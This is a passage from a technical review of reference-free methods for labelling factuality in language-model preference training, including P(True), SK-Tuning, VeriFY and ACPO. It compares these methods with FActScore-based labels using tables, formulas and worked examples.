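They found a similar pattern in commercial models. GPT 5.4, at a low reasoning setting, gave the correct final score for about 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If the two verdicts are independent, the model will accept the correct score and reject the incorrect one in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases, and do the reverse in 2.4%. In the other 27%, it will give both the same verdict. Breaking those ties at random would rank the correct score above the incorrect one 84% of the time.

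This is much better evidence for self-judgement than the 2023 results, but the advantage of judging over producing depends on how much text covers the subject. Models became good at both producing and judging claims about recent stock-market prices, which many sources report. They never became reliable at both for lottery numbers, which few sources repeat. Self-judgement should therefore help most with facts that a model has partly learned.

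Davidson and colleagues also found that when they trained the open models on a changed version of a fact, the models began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one as true. Labels based on such verdicts could not separate current claims from outdated ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder version of this problem with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. More reasoning did not help much overall, and it made the GPT models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

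The researchers supplied the false basketball scores, but a preference label requires the model to judge its own errors. Those are probably harder to catch, since the model generated them as plausible answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested this by having five small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then give a P(True) for each answer they chose. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

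| Model | AUROC on ARC-Challenge | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.886 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.494 |

The models varied widely in how well they judged their own answers. Qwen2.5-7B was a good judge of its science answers, while TinyLlama tended to give its wrong answers on TruthfulQA a higher P(True) than its right ones, so its labels would do harm there. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the DeepSeek model is the largest of the five. However, it answered only 28% of the science questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test format may not have suited it.

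The prompt's wording mattered too. Presenting the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620 but changed Qwen2.5-7B's by only 0.002. Phalod also compared P(True) with a score that takes less compute, based on the total probability of the chosen answer's tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, this score did worse than P(True) on science (0.753) and better on TruthfulQA (0.742). Asking the extra question therefore may not improve on probabilities the model has already computed.

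For the largest recent models, the closest evidence concerns stated confidence. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) scores the confidence that models report with their answers to up to 1,500 MMLU questions. The AUROC was 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.734 for DeepSeek V3.2. Stated confidence evidently separates many of these models' right answers from their wrong ones, although P(True) may behave differently. The figures also pool questions on many subjects, and ranking answers across such questions is easier than ranking two responses to one prompt.

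If a provider hides token probabilities, a developer can ask the model for its verdict several times. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) scores each claim by the share of "True" verdicts among ten samples. This takes ten calls per claim and allows only eleven possible scores, so ties become more common.

### Why overconfidence can change the label

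Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's raw P(True) was too high. On CommonSenseQA, answers at a given confidence level tended to be correct less often than that level implied.

Because the truthfulness score is an average, inflated scores can rank whole responses incorrectly even when they rank individual claims correctly. Suppose response A has two claims with 90% and 10% chances of being true, and both claims in response B have a 55% chance. B has the higher expected precision, 0.55 against 0.50. If an overconfident judge scores the 90% claim at 0.98, the 55% claims at 0.65 and the 10% claim at 0.40, the claims are still in the right order, but A now averages 0.69 and B averages 0.65, so the label favours the wrong response. A judge that rarely gives very low scores will overrate responses with a few obvious errors.

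### SK-Tuning and its gold answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is Self-Knowledge Tuning (SK-Tuning), which trains a copy of the model to give better verdicts. The developer starts with questions that have known correct answers (gold answers) and samples 30 answers to each from the model. A small classifier compares each sampled answer with the gold answer and counts it as correct if the two imply each other. The developer then puts each sampled answer into the True/False prompt, where the right verdict is "True" if the answer was counted as correct and "False" otherwise.

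Repeated answers stay in the data. If the model answers "Paris" 27 times and "Vienna" 3 times, the question produces 27 examples with the verdict "True" and 3 with "False". Removing the duplicates would leave one of each, as if the model were right only half the time. Zhang and colleagues say keeping the duplicates improves calibration.

The training minimises this loss, averaged over all examples:

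$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\log \pi(r_+ \mid q, a) - \log \pi(r_- \mid q, a)\right)$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the sampled answer, *r*<sub>+</sub> is the right verdict and *r*<sub>−</sub> is the wrong one. The formula resembles DPO but has no starting model and no β. It also simplifies. If the model gives the right verdict a probability *p*<sub>+</sub> and the wrong one *p*<sub>−</sub>, then

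$$L = -\log \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}$$

This is the standard loss for a yes/no classifier. It penalises overconfidence and is lowest when the judge's confidence matches the fraction of answers that are correct. Suppose 60% of a group of answers are correct and the judge cannot tell them apart. If it gives them all a P(True) of 0.9, the average loss is 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.98. If it gives them all 0.6, the loss is 0.67, the lowest possible for that group.

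The data came from 49,862 prompts based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from 17 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt had 30 answers, which makes 2,470,860 examples in total.

Each of those examples depends on a gold answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their framework needs no external knowledge, which is true of raw P(True) but not of the SK-Tuned version, whose labels are reference-free only after a supervised calibration stage. That stage may have taught the judge some facts as well as how confident to be. Many of the questions the judge was tuned on came from Wikipedia, which FActScore also uses to check biographies.

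The next table shows how well Llama-2-7B judges multiple-choice answers. AUROC here compares the correct option with a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Dataset | AUROC, raw P(True) | AUROC, SK-Tuned | Accuracy, raw P(True) | Accuracy, SK-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.513 | 0.590 | 32.6% | 44.0% |
| CommonSenseQA | 0.798 | 0.847 | 65.0% | 70.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.717 | 0.757 | 65.4% | 67.4% |
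| MedQA | 0.528 | 0.604 | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.671 | 43.3% | 49.9% |

SK-Tuning improved every result and raised AUROC most on the three datasets where the raw score was weakest. The tuned judge was still far from reliable on medical questions. Its AUROC of 0.604 means it scored the incorrect answer above the correct one in about 40% of comparisons, down from 47% before tuning. Averaging over 20 or more claims can cancel only the part of this error that varies randomly from claim to claim.

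### What the labels did for the trained models

Zhang and colleagues used both judges to label responses, trained the original models with DPO, and tested them on biographies of 100 people. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per biography, along with the FActScore.

| Model | Source of labels | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | No preference training | 7.70 | 16.92 | 30.72% |
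| Llama-1-7B | Raw P(True) | 6.21 | 13.19 | 31.33% |
| Llama-1-7B | SK-Tuned judge | 8.54 | 13.49 | 38.28% |
| Llama-2-7B | No preference training | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.54% |
| Llama-2-7B | Raw P(True) | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.73% |
| Llama-2-7B | SK-Tuned judge | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.50% |

With the SK-Tuned judge, Llama-2 gained 6.0 points and Llama-1 gained 7.6, compared with only 2.2 and 0.6 with the strictly reference-free labels. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the gold answers. With raw P(True), both models wrote fewer incorrect claims but also fewer correct ones.

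The SK-Tuned judge affected the two models differently. Llama-1 wrote more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones, while Llama-2 wrote more of both. Llama-2's precision rose because its correct claims increased faster, but its average number of errors per biography also rose, from 12.7 to 14.4.

The results on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions also favour the SK-Tuned judge. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 rated 50.4% of Llama-2's answers as truthful before factuality training. Training on raw P(True) lowered this to 44.5%, while training with the SK-Tuned judge raised it to 55.1%. The main measure, the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, rose from 39.0% to 41.1% with raw P(True) and to 53.4% with the SK-Tuned judge. A developer who looked only at this measure would miss the drop in truthfulness caused by training on raw P(True).

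On the multiple-choice version, Llama-2's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 43.2% after training with raw P(True) and to 44.1% with the SK-Tuned judge. Some of this gain comes from a change in scoring. The researchers scored the untrained model by the probability of each answer, but they had the trained models choose the option with the highest P(True). When the untrained model also chose by P(True), it scored 32.6% on nearly the same questions.

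### Training self-verification directly

Later work has trained models to check their answers as they write them. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia et al., 2026) presents a method called VeriFY, which builds training examples from TriviaQA questions. The model to be trained first answers a question. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, then writes a related question to test that answer, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something that would follow from the answer. The smaller model answers the new question without seeing its initial answer, then answers the original again with the new question and answer in view. The example ends with an answer if the larger model judges that the initial and revised answers agree, and with a refusal otherwise.

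Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to go through the whole sequence on its own. VeriFY is related to P(True) labelling but isn't a version of it, because it doesn't use preference pairs.

The training signal uses gold answers in two places. The researchers compare the initial and revised answers with TriviaQA's reference answers and exclude the wrong ones from the loss, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them. Two other language models check the answers to the new questions. The researchers also use the reference answers to filter the examples, keeping only those where the initial answer is right and the two answers agree, or where the initial answer is wrong and the two answers disagree.

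Altinisik and colleagues say that the correctness marks are not direct training targets. But after filtering, every correct initial answer is paired with "consistent" and every incorrect one with "inconsistent", so the model learns to give verdicts that always match the gold labels. The filter also removes every case in which the model gave a wrong answer and stood by it, so the model gets no practice at refusing to answer when it makes a confident error.

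The method worked well on trivia. The table shows results for three of the eight models, each trained with the version that excludes everything in an example up to and including its last wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers, before and after | Incorrect answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 61.1% | 32.2% → 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% |

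For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, errors fell by much more than correct answers did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two drops were much closer, at 5.1 percentage points for errors and 4.1 for correct answers. Some of the benefit carried over to other question sets. On the HotpotQA questions that Gemma-2-9B answered, its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 54.3%. The gold answers therefore don't have to come from the same dataset as the questions a model will be asked, although these tests covered only short factual questions and no long responses.

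The examples did not transfer well between families of models. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer about 30% of the trivia questions after training on examples built from its own answers, but only 0.3% after training on examples built from Gemma-2-9B's answers. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently. A simpler explanation is that the examples reflect which questions Gemma gets wrong, and Qwen gets different ones wrong. Either explanation is a reason to build the examples from the answers of the model being trained.

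## Can agreement between full responses serve as the label?

FactTune-MC and P(True) both require asking a model further questions about the claims it has written. Comparing full responses avoids this step, because several responses to the same prompt already provide evidence about each other's accuracy. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) uses the agreement between responses to build preference pairs. Its method, ACPO, does not need a larger language model to extract claims or write questions.

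### From voting on answers to voting on sentences

Agreement is easiest to measure when every response ends in a short answer, such as the solution to a maths problem. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) counted how many sampled responses to a reasoning problem reached each answer, then trained models to prefer a response with the most common answer. Their loss weights each pair of responses based on the votes for their answers, and the weight is zero if the two answers tie.

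The winning answer's share of the votes grew with each round of training. Prasad and colleagues suspect this happened because the models became more accurate, preference training made their responses less varied, and a single response came to give the answer that a majority vote would have chosen. Less variety would raise agreement even if accuracy stayed the same.

Two full biographies almost never match, so a developer has to look for agreement between their parts. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) does this when a model answers a user's question, but does not train on the result. The method splits several sampled responses into parts, groups parts with similar meanings, and merges the consistent ones into a new answer. An earlier method, Universal Self-Consistency, picks the best single response and so loses any facts that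 appear only in the others. Atomic Self-Consistency treats each sentence as one part, because using a language model to split so many responses into atomic claims would have been extremely expensive.

The disadvantage of merging is that every user question requires many samples. Chen and colleagues, two of whom helped develop atomic self-consistency, moved this sampling to training.

### How ACPO scores a response

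The 2,097 training prompts come from LongFact, a dataset of questions that cover many topics and request as many specific details as possible. For each prompt, the developer samples 30 responses and splits them into sentences. SimCSE, a small language model, turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.

A clustering program starts with every sentence in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two closest clusters and stops when no two have an average cosine distance within 0.15. (Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so embeddings that point the same way have a distance of 0.) A cluster is consistent if it contains at least Θ sentences. The truthfulness score of a response *y* with *k* sentences is

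$$s(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if sentence } j \text{ is in a consistent cluster} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developer pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and discards the other 28. Training therefore uses 2,097 pairs from 62,910 responses.

Here is an invented example with four responses about Ma and Θ set to 2.

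| Response | Sentences, with the size of each cluster | Score | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Born in Paris (2), plays the cello (3), graduated from Harvard (2) | +3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | Plays the cello (3), graduated from Yale (2) | +2 | 1 of 2 |
| C | Born in Paris (2), plays the cello (3), graduated from Harvard (2), sister called Yeou-Cheng (1) | +2 | 4 of 4 |
| D | Born in Vienna (1), plays the flute (1), graduated from Yale (2) | −1 | 0 of 3 |

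The developer prefers A over D, which is the right label. But B and C score the same, even though half of B is false and all of C is true. B gets a point for the false claim about Yale because D repeats it, and C loses a point because no other response mentions Ma's sister.

Chen and colleagues show a real pair of responses about the De Beers diamond monopoly. The rejected response invents a rival company called Cut Stone, a government plan to nationalise the diamond industry in 1981, and a lawsuit by the American Antitrust Institute. Inventions this specific are unlikely to recur in other samples, so ACPO should catch this kind of error.

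### A puzzle about the threshold

Chen and colleagues set Θ to 1 in the appendix of their May 2025 preprint. Every cluster contains at least one sentence, so under the stated rule all clusters would be consistent and the score would equal the number of sentences in the response. In the example above, the scores would be 3, 2, 4 and 3, and the developer would prefer the longest response, C, over the shortest, B.

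The experiments can't have worked this way, because the same preprint reports an average score of −5.61 for the untrained Phi-3 on biographies. A negative score is impossible if every sentence earns +1. The version published in December 2025 gives the threshold as 2 in both the main text and the appendix, and adds a test with a threshold of 3. The preprint's threshold of 1 was probably a mistake, or it meant that a consistent cluster must have more than one sentence.

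### What a match does and does not show

A threshold of 2 is lenient when there are 30 responses. Suppose the model includes a particular statement in a share *p* of its responses. If one response contains it, the chance that at least one of the other 29 does too is

$$1 - (1-p)^{29}$$

This is 77% if *p* is 5% and 95% if *p* is 10%. An error that the model makes in one response out of ten will therefore nearly always get +1, the same as a fact that appears in all 30. ACPO mainly penalises statements that the model makes only once.

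The share *p* also depends on both how often the model brings up a subject and how often it then gives a particular answer. Suppose 90% of the biographies mention Ma's birthplace, and one in ten of those wrongly gives it as Vienna. The error then appears in 9% of all biographies and has a 94% chance of a match. If only 2% of biographies name his sister, but always correctly, her name has a 44% chance of a match. The false statement is more than twice as likely to earn a point as the true one. Asking direct questions and counting the answers that match each claim would avoid this problem, because Vienna would score about 0.10 and the sister's name about 1.00.

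Using sentences instead of atomic claims also makes the score less precise. On average, a Llama-3 response to a LongFact training prompt contributes to 23 clusters, and a Phi-3 response to 14. FActScore finds about 121 and 90 claims, respectively, in the untrained models' responses to the test prompts. Each sentence therefore contains roughly five or six claims, and one wrong date might not move it to a different cluster. Short sentences can also be clustered wrongly, since "Ma was born in Paris" and "Ma was born in Vienna" differ by one word and might have embeddings closer than 0.15. Chen and colleagues don't report how often SimCSE makes such mistakes, but they note that ACPO would also work with a more exact way of splitting text, although using a large model for this would lose much of the saving.

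### Why the sum rewards length

FactTune-MC and P(True) average over claims, so adding a claim can raise or lower the score. ACPO adds up points instead, so without the −1 penalty, another sentence could never lower the score, and a developer would tend to prefer whichever response had the most sentences.

The penalty changes this. If a new sentence has a probability *q* of landing in a consistent cluster, it changes the expected score by

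$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

This is positive only if *q* is above one half, so a longer response scores higher only if its additional sentences are more likely than not to have a match. A developer who cared more about precision could use a larger penalty. For example, a penalty of 3 would raise the break-even value of *q* to three quarters.

The published cluster counts give a rough estimate of *q*. Llama-3's responses form about 290 clusters per prompt, with 1.8 inconsistent clusters for every consistent one. That means about 186 sentences have no match, or 6 per response, so roughly 73% of the sentences in a response have a match. For Phi-3, with 245 clusters and a ratio of 3 to 1, about 56% do. An average sentence therefore adds 0.46 points to a Llama-3 response but only 0.13 to a Phi-3 response.

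This helps explain why the same rule had opposite effects on length. Llama-3's preferred responses were about 5% longer than the rejected ones, while Phi-3's were about 6% shorter. Since even Phi-3's average sentence adds a little to the score, the extra sentences in its longer responses probably have matches less often than average.

Chen and colleagues tried to balance the lengths of the top five and bottom five responses by replacing one or two of the bottom five with responses chosen for their length. Compared with standard ACPO, replacing two responses raised precision in two of the four combinations of model and test set and lowered it in the other two. The preprint calls the overall effect inconclusive, which is a better description than the published version's claim that the same numbers show an improvement. The preprint also describes a test in which they divided the log probabilities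 in the DPO loss by response length. The model learned almost nothing for 300 steps and then began to produce incoherent text.

Labels based on precision usually have the opposite problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that more factual responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, and that training with DPO therefore makes answers much shorter. ACPO's penalty limits the reward for length without directly rewarding brevity, but the balance depends on how often the model repeats itself across samples.

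### Gains over the untrained models

Chen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has about four billion parameters. They tested both on other LongFact questions and on the biography prompts of Min and colleagues. Their main results compare a trained model that always picks the most probable token with an untrained one that samples tokens at a temperature of 0.6. For a fairer comparison, the table below uses their figures for untrained models that also always pick the most probable token. The numbers of correct and incorrect claims are estimates from multiplying the average precision by the average number of claims.

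| Model | Test set | Factual precision | Claims per response | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LongFact | 79.5% → 82.1% | 121.6 → 143.8 | 97 → 118 | 25 → 26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Biographies | 55.3% → 58.0% | 61.1 → 68.0 | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3-mini | LongFact | 79.8% → 84.6% | 91.1 → 70.7 | 73 → 60 | 18 → 11 |
| Phi-3-mini | Biographies | 42.9% → 51.8% | 85.3 → 67.1 | 37 → 35 | 49 → 32 |

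Precision rose in all four cases, but for different reasons. Llama-3 added many correct claims and few incorrect ones. Phi-3 wrote less, and on biographies it dropped about 16 incorrect claims for every 2 correct ones. But on LongFact it lost more correct claims (13) than incorrect ones (7), so its responses became more precise but noticeably less detailed.

The biography results are encouraging because none of the training prompts came from that test set, so what both models learned carried over to a different kind of question. But the paper gives no error ranges, and Llama-3's gains of 2.6 and 2.7 points are small enough that a second training run could change them noticeably.

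For Llama-3 on LongFact, the researchers also report F1, which combines precision with recall (here, how much correct information the response contains). F1 rose from 75.9 to 83.8, while the number of claims in this test rose from about 101 to 120. Longer responses have more room for correct claims, so length alone could explain part of this gain.

### Which parts of the method matter

Most of the ablations, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, used Phi-3 and biographies. The claim counts in the last two columns are again estimates.

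| Setup | Factual precision | Claims | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.9% | 85.3 | 37 | 49 |
| ACPO | 51.8% | 67.1 | 35 | 32 |
| ACPO with a threshold of 3 | 50.4% | 48.7 | 25 | 24 |
| ACPO with the top five and bottom five | 49.4% | 64.3 | 32 | 33 |
| ACPO without the penalty | 46.9% | 99.7 | 47 | 53 |
| Longest response preferred | 41.3% | 97.6 | 40 | 57 |
| Shortest response preferred | 42.8% | 10.6 | 5 | 6 |

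Removing the penalty lowered precision by 4.9 points and increased the number of claims by almost half. Chen and colleagues note that this variant makes about the same number of claims as a model trained to prefer the longest response, and they conclude that the penalty keeps the method from simply rewarding length. They are right, but the points for matching sentences also carry information beyond length, since the variant was 5.6 points more precise than the model trained on length. The variant also wrote more correct claims than any other model in the table, which might suit a developer who values coverage.

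Preferring the shortest response cut the output to about 11 claims and left precision unchanged. This is good evidence that ACPO's gain on biographies does not come from brevity alone, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched. ACPO used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, while the two length-based variants used a random response.

Requiring a third matching sentence reduced both precision and length. Long responses are less likely to keep a high score under this stricter threshold, so the developer tends to prefer shorter ones.

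Lowering the sampling temperature could not replace training either. Across six temperatures from 0 to 1.5, the untrained Phi-3 never did better than 43.2%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agreement could help without training. They sampled several responses from the untrained model and kept the one with the highest ACPO score, which raised precision from 42.9% to 45.7%. The trained model reached 51.8% with a single response and 54.0% with the same selection method. Chen and colleagues call this method atomic self-consistency, but the original method of that name merges parts of many responses instead of selecting one, so the results don't show that training beats merging.

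Agreement can help rank responses from one model without being a reliable measure of whether one model is more truthful than another. In the same test, the responses selected from the untrained model had an average agreement score of 4.10. Single responses from the trained model averaged only 1.27 but were more precise. A second round of training raised the score of single responses to 2.30, but their precision fell to 48.2%.

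### What the labels cost

The compute needed for labeling depends on the number of responses per prompt (*m*), claims per response (*f*) and answers sampled per claim (*k*). All three methods start with *m* responses. FactTune-MC and P(True) then use GPT-3.5 to extract claims and write questions. Chen and colleagues count two calls per claim, or 2*mf* in total, but one call can extract all the claims in a response. This reduces the total to *m*(1 + *f*), with one extraction call per response and one question call per claim. FactTune-MC then samples *k* answers per claim, while P(True) needs one verdict per claim.

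The next table shows the results of these formulas for one LongFact prompt, using 30 responses, 121 claims per response (the figure for untrained Llama-3) and 20 answers per claim.

| Method | GPT-3.5 calls | Outputs from the scored model |
|---|---|---|
| FactTune-MC | *m*(1 + *f*) = 3,660 | *m* + *kmf* = 72,630 |
| P(True) | *m*(1 + *f*) = 3,660 | *m* + *mf* = 3,660 |
| ACPO | 0 | *m* = 30 |

The difference in computing time is smaller than the difference in these counts, because a full response takes much longer to generate than a short answer or a one-letter verdict. ACPO must also embed and cluster about 690 sentences per prompt, but it avoids thousands of calls to an outside model.

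Chen and colleagues say they did not compare ACPO with FactTune partly because labelling LongFact would have taken 2 million GPT-3.5 calls. With their formula and 30 responses for each of the 2,097 prompts, that figure implies about 16 claims per response:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{2{,}097 \times 30 \times 2} \approx 15.9$$

This is close to the number of sentences in a response and far below the number of atomic claims. With 121 claims, the same formula gives about 15 million calls, and the smaller count gives 7.7 million. With the ten responses per biography that Tian and colleagues used, the smaller count gives about 1.9 million calls for Phi-3 and 2.6 million for Llama-3. Two million is therefore a fair estimate of what FactTune would require in practice, although the stated formula reaches it only by counting too few claims.

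In the researchers' measurements, ACPO took 3.3 seconds to build preference data for one example, including 2.9 seconds to embed the sentences. Having GPT-4 verify every sentence took 922 seconds, and having it extract and verify atomic claims took 1,376. At those rates, without parallel processing, the full training set would take about two hours with ACPO and 33 days with the slowest method.

The slowest method is named after Zhang and colleagues' system, but that system did not use GPT-4 to make its labels, so the timing doesn't measure how long P(True) labeling takes. The comparison also covers only the scoring, not the sampling of the 30 responses, which every method needs.

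ACPO's clearest advantage over the other reference-free labels is that it needs less compute. It is unclear whether its labels are also more accurate, because Chen and colleagues did not compare it with FactTune-MC or P(True). The only trained baseline they tested was FactAlign, which learns from retrieval-verified labels.

### Later work on long responses

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to ACPO for long responses, but it gives up one of ACPO's main attractions by relying on an external source. It samples eight responses per prompt from a base model (one with no instruction training), extracts the claims, and checks each one against Wikipedia. Supported claims go into a checklist for the prompt, after a filter removes duplicates and unimportant items. Supported and refuted claims together train a small model to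 score the truth of new claims.

The main training stage then runs without retrieval. The model earns a reward for covering items on the checklist, for not contradicting them, and for a high average truth score across all its claims, with a penalty for excessive length. Scoring coverage separately from average truth avoids much of the difficulty with ACPO's single sum. The method uses Wikipedia to determine which claims are correct, whereas ACPO treats repetition as a sign of truth. Li and colleagues describe the reward signals as coming entirely from the base model's internal knowledge, but this is true only of the claims themselves.

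Other researchers have applied agreement to reasoning. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) compares each step of a model's reasoning with other attempts at the same problem and rewards the steps they support. It weights each attempt based on its outcome reward, so an unsuccessful attempt can count less than a successful one. ACPO has no outcome rewards and weights every response equally. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) reviews several methods that train a model on its majority answer or reduce the variety of meanings in its answers.

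*LoVeC* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by using reinforcement learning to train a model to add a confidence score to each statement as it writes. The paper reports better calibration than traditional self-consistency methods at 20 times the speed. These scores could in principle replace clusters as the basis for a label, although a developer would first have to train the model to produce them.

Independent tests of related methods give reason for caution about all of these gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality training methods and could not fully reproduce the results of any. ACPO was not among them, but one of the five, FAITH, uses agreement between sampled answers to estimate whether a model knows something. FAITH's final training stage originally raised precision by an average of 1.20 points across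 four datasets, but by 0.33 points in the reproduction, which left out one of the method's five stages.

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama-3.1 model with each of the five methods and found almost no significant improvements over the untrained model. They also found that FActScore and similar measures count supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that wrote long answers. ACPO is vulnerable to the same problem because a sentence can score a point by recurring across samples, even if it doesn't help answer the question.

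## How closely do these labels track retrieval-verified ones?

Reference-free labels could match retrieval-verified ones by ranking the same response higher in most pairs, or by producing equally factual models after training. Neither kind of match guarantees the other. If the labels disagree only on pairs where one response is 81% correct and the other 80%, the disagreement does almost no harm. But if they disagree on one pair in ten, and the reference-free labels always rank a response with unusual true details lower in those pairs, training on them will tend to remove such details.

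### Agreement on single pairs

No published study seems to report how often the two kinds of label agree. Tian and colleagues could have measured this, because they built preference pairs with both FActScore and model confidence, but they report only how the trained models performed. The closest evidence comes from studies that correlate an internal signal with FActScore across many prompts.

In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled several long answers to each question and used a small classifier to estimate how strongly the other answers support each sentence. Low support means high uncertainty. They then measured the correlation between a model's uncertainty about each question and the FActScore of its first answer. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be no relationship. Pearson's measure uses the values, and Spearman's uses only their ranks.

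| Model | Average FActScore | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | −0.71 | −0.67 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 55.7% | −0.74 | −0.75 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47.2% | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | −0.85 | −0.81 |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.5% | −0.72 | −0.71 |

These correlations are strong for a signal that uses no outside text. The total probability of the response correlated much more weakly, with Pearson coefficients between −0.17 and −0.29 on the three open models. The signal was weakest for GPT-4, the most accurate model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's scores cluster tightly, with few cases of high uncertainty, partly because it declined to answer about 13% of the questions.

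Newer models show a similar pattern. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between confidence and factuality on biographies, which are positive because the study scores confidence instead of uncertainty. When the score measured whether other responses support each claim, the correlation was 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini but 0.44 for GPT-4o, and 0.58 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores based on whether answers to the same question matched exactly, the closest to FactTune-MC, did worse for all five models, at 0.30 to 0.57. Some of that deficit came from requiring exact matches, because a score based on whether the answers contradict each other equalled the support-based score for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

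A correlation can give a rough idea of how often two scores would agree on a pair. If the scores have a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the chance that they put two randomly chosen responses in the same order is

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The two sets of labels would agree on about 70% of pairs when *r* is 0.60 and 82% when *r* is 0.85. Even at the strongest correlation in the table, they would disagree on nearly one pair in five.

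The correlation for preference pairs is probably lower, because these correlations, like most AUROC figures, compare answers to different questions. Suppose a response's factual precision is the sum of a topic effect, which reflects how well the model knows the person, and a separate response effect, and that its confidence score has the same topic effect but an unrelated response effect. If the topic effect has a variance of 1 and each response effect a variance of 0.5, the overall correlation is 1/1.5 = 0.67. But two biographies of the same person share the topic effect, so choosing the one with higher confidence would identify the more factual one no more often than chance.

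LUQ's uncertainty score is an average over all the answers to a question, so it cannot rank one answer above another. The calculation produces a confidence score for each answer as an intermediate step, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not test how well these scores rank answers to the same question. They list their focus on a model's overall uncertainty, rather than on individual instances, as a limitation.

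Averages can also hide errors in individual claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found that models that look well calibrated on whole responses are poorly calibrated on atomic claims. This matters for preference pairs because two biographies of the same person usually share many claims. If they share 20 of 25, the label depends on the other five in each. The paper also found that when models judge their own claims, their confidence falls as a response goes on. Unless accuracy falls at the same rate, averaging P(True) will penalize longer responses.

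A weak signal can still produce decent labels if the developer picks the pairs well. With a correlation of 0.3 among responses to one prompt, the formula predicts that a random pair will be labeled correctly about 60% of the time. If the developer samples 30 responses and pairs only the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one, their scores are about four standard deviations apart on average, and the label is right about 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues choose their pairs this way, and so do Li and colleagues in the DPO version of their method. Tian and colleagues use every pair whose scores aren't tied.

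### Training the same model on both kinds of label

Tian and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the trained models. FactTune-FS (FS stands for FActScore) is meant to differ from FactTune-MC only in taking its truthfulness scores from FActScore. The table gives factual precision in the 2023 version. For Llama-1 and Llama-2, "before" means after ordinary fine-tuning and before DPO. The last column is the share of the retrieval gain that the confidence labels recovered:

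$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{f_{\text{MC}} - f_{\text{before}}}{f_{\text{FS}} - f_{\text{before}}}$$

| Model | Task | Before | FactTune-MC | FactTune-FS | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | Biographies | 56.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% | 88% |
| Llama-1-7B | Medical | 63.0% | 64.2% | 70.7% | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | Biographies | 70.1% | 84.6% | 89.5% | 75% |
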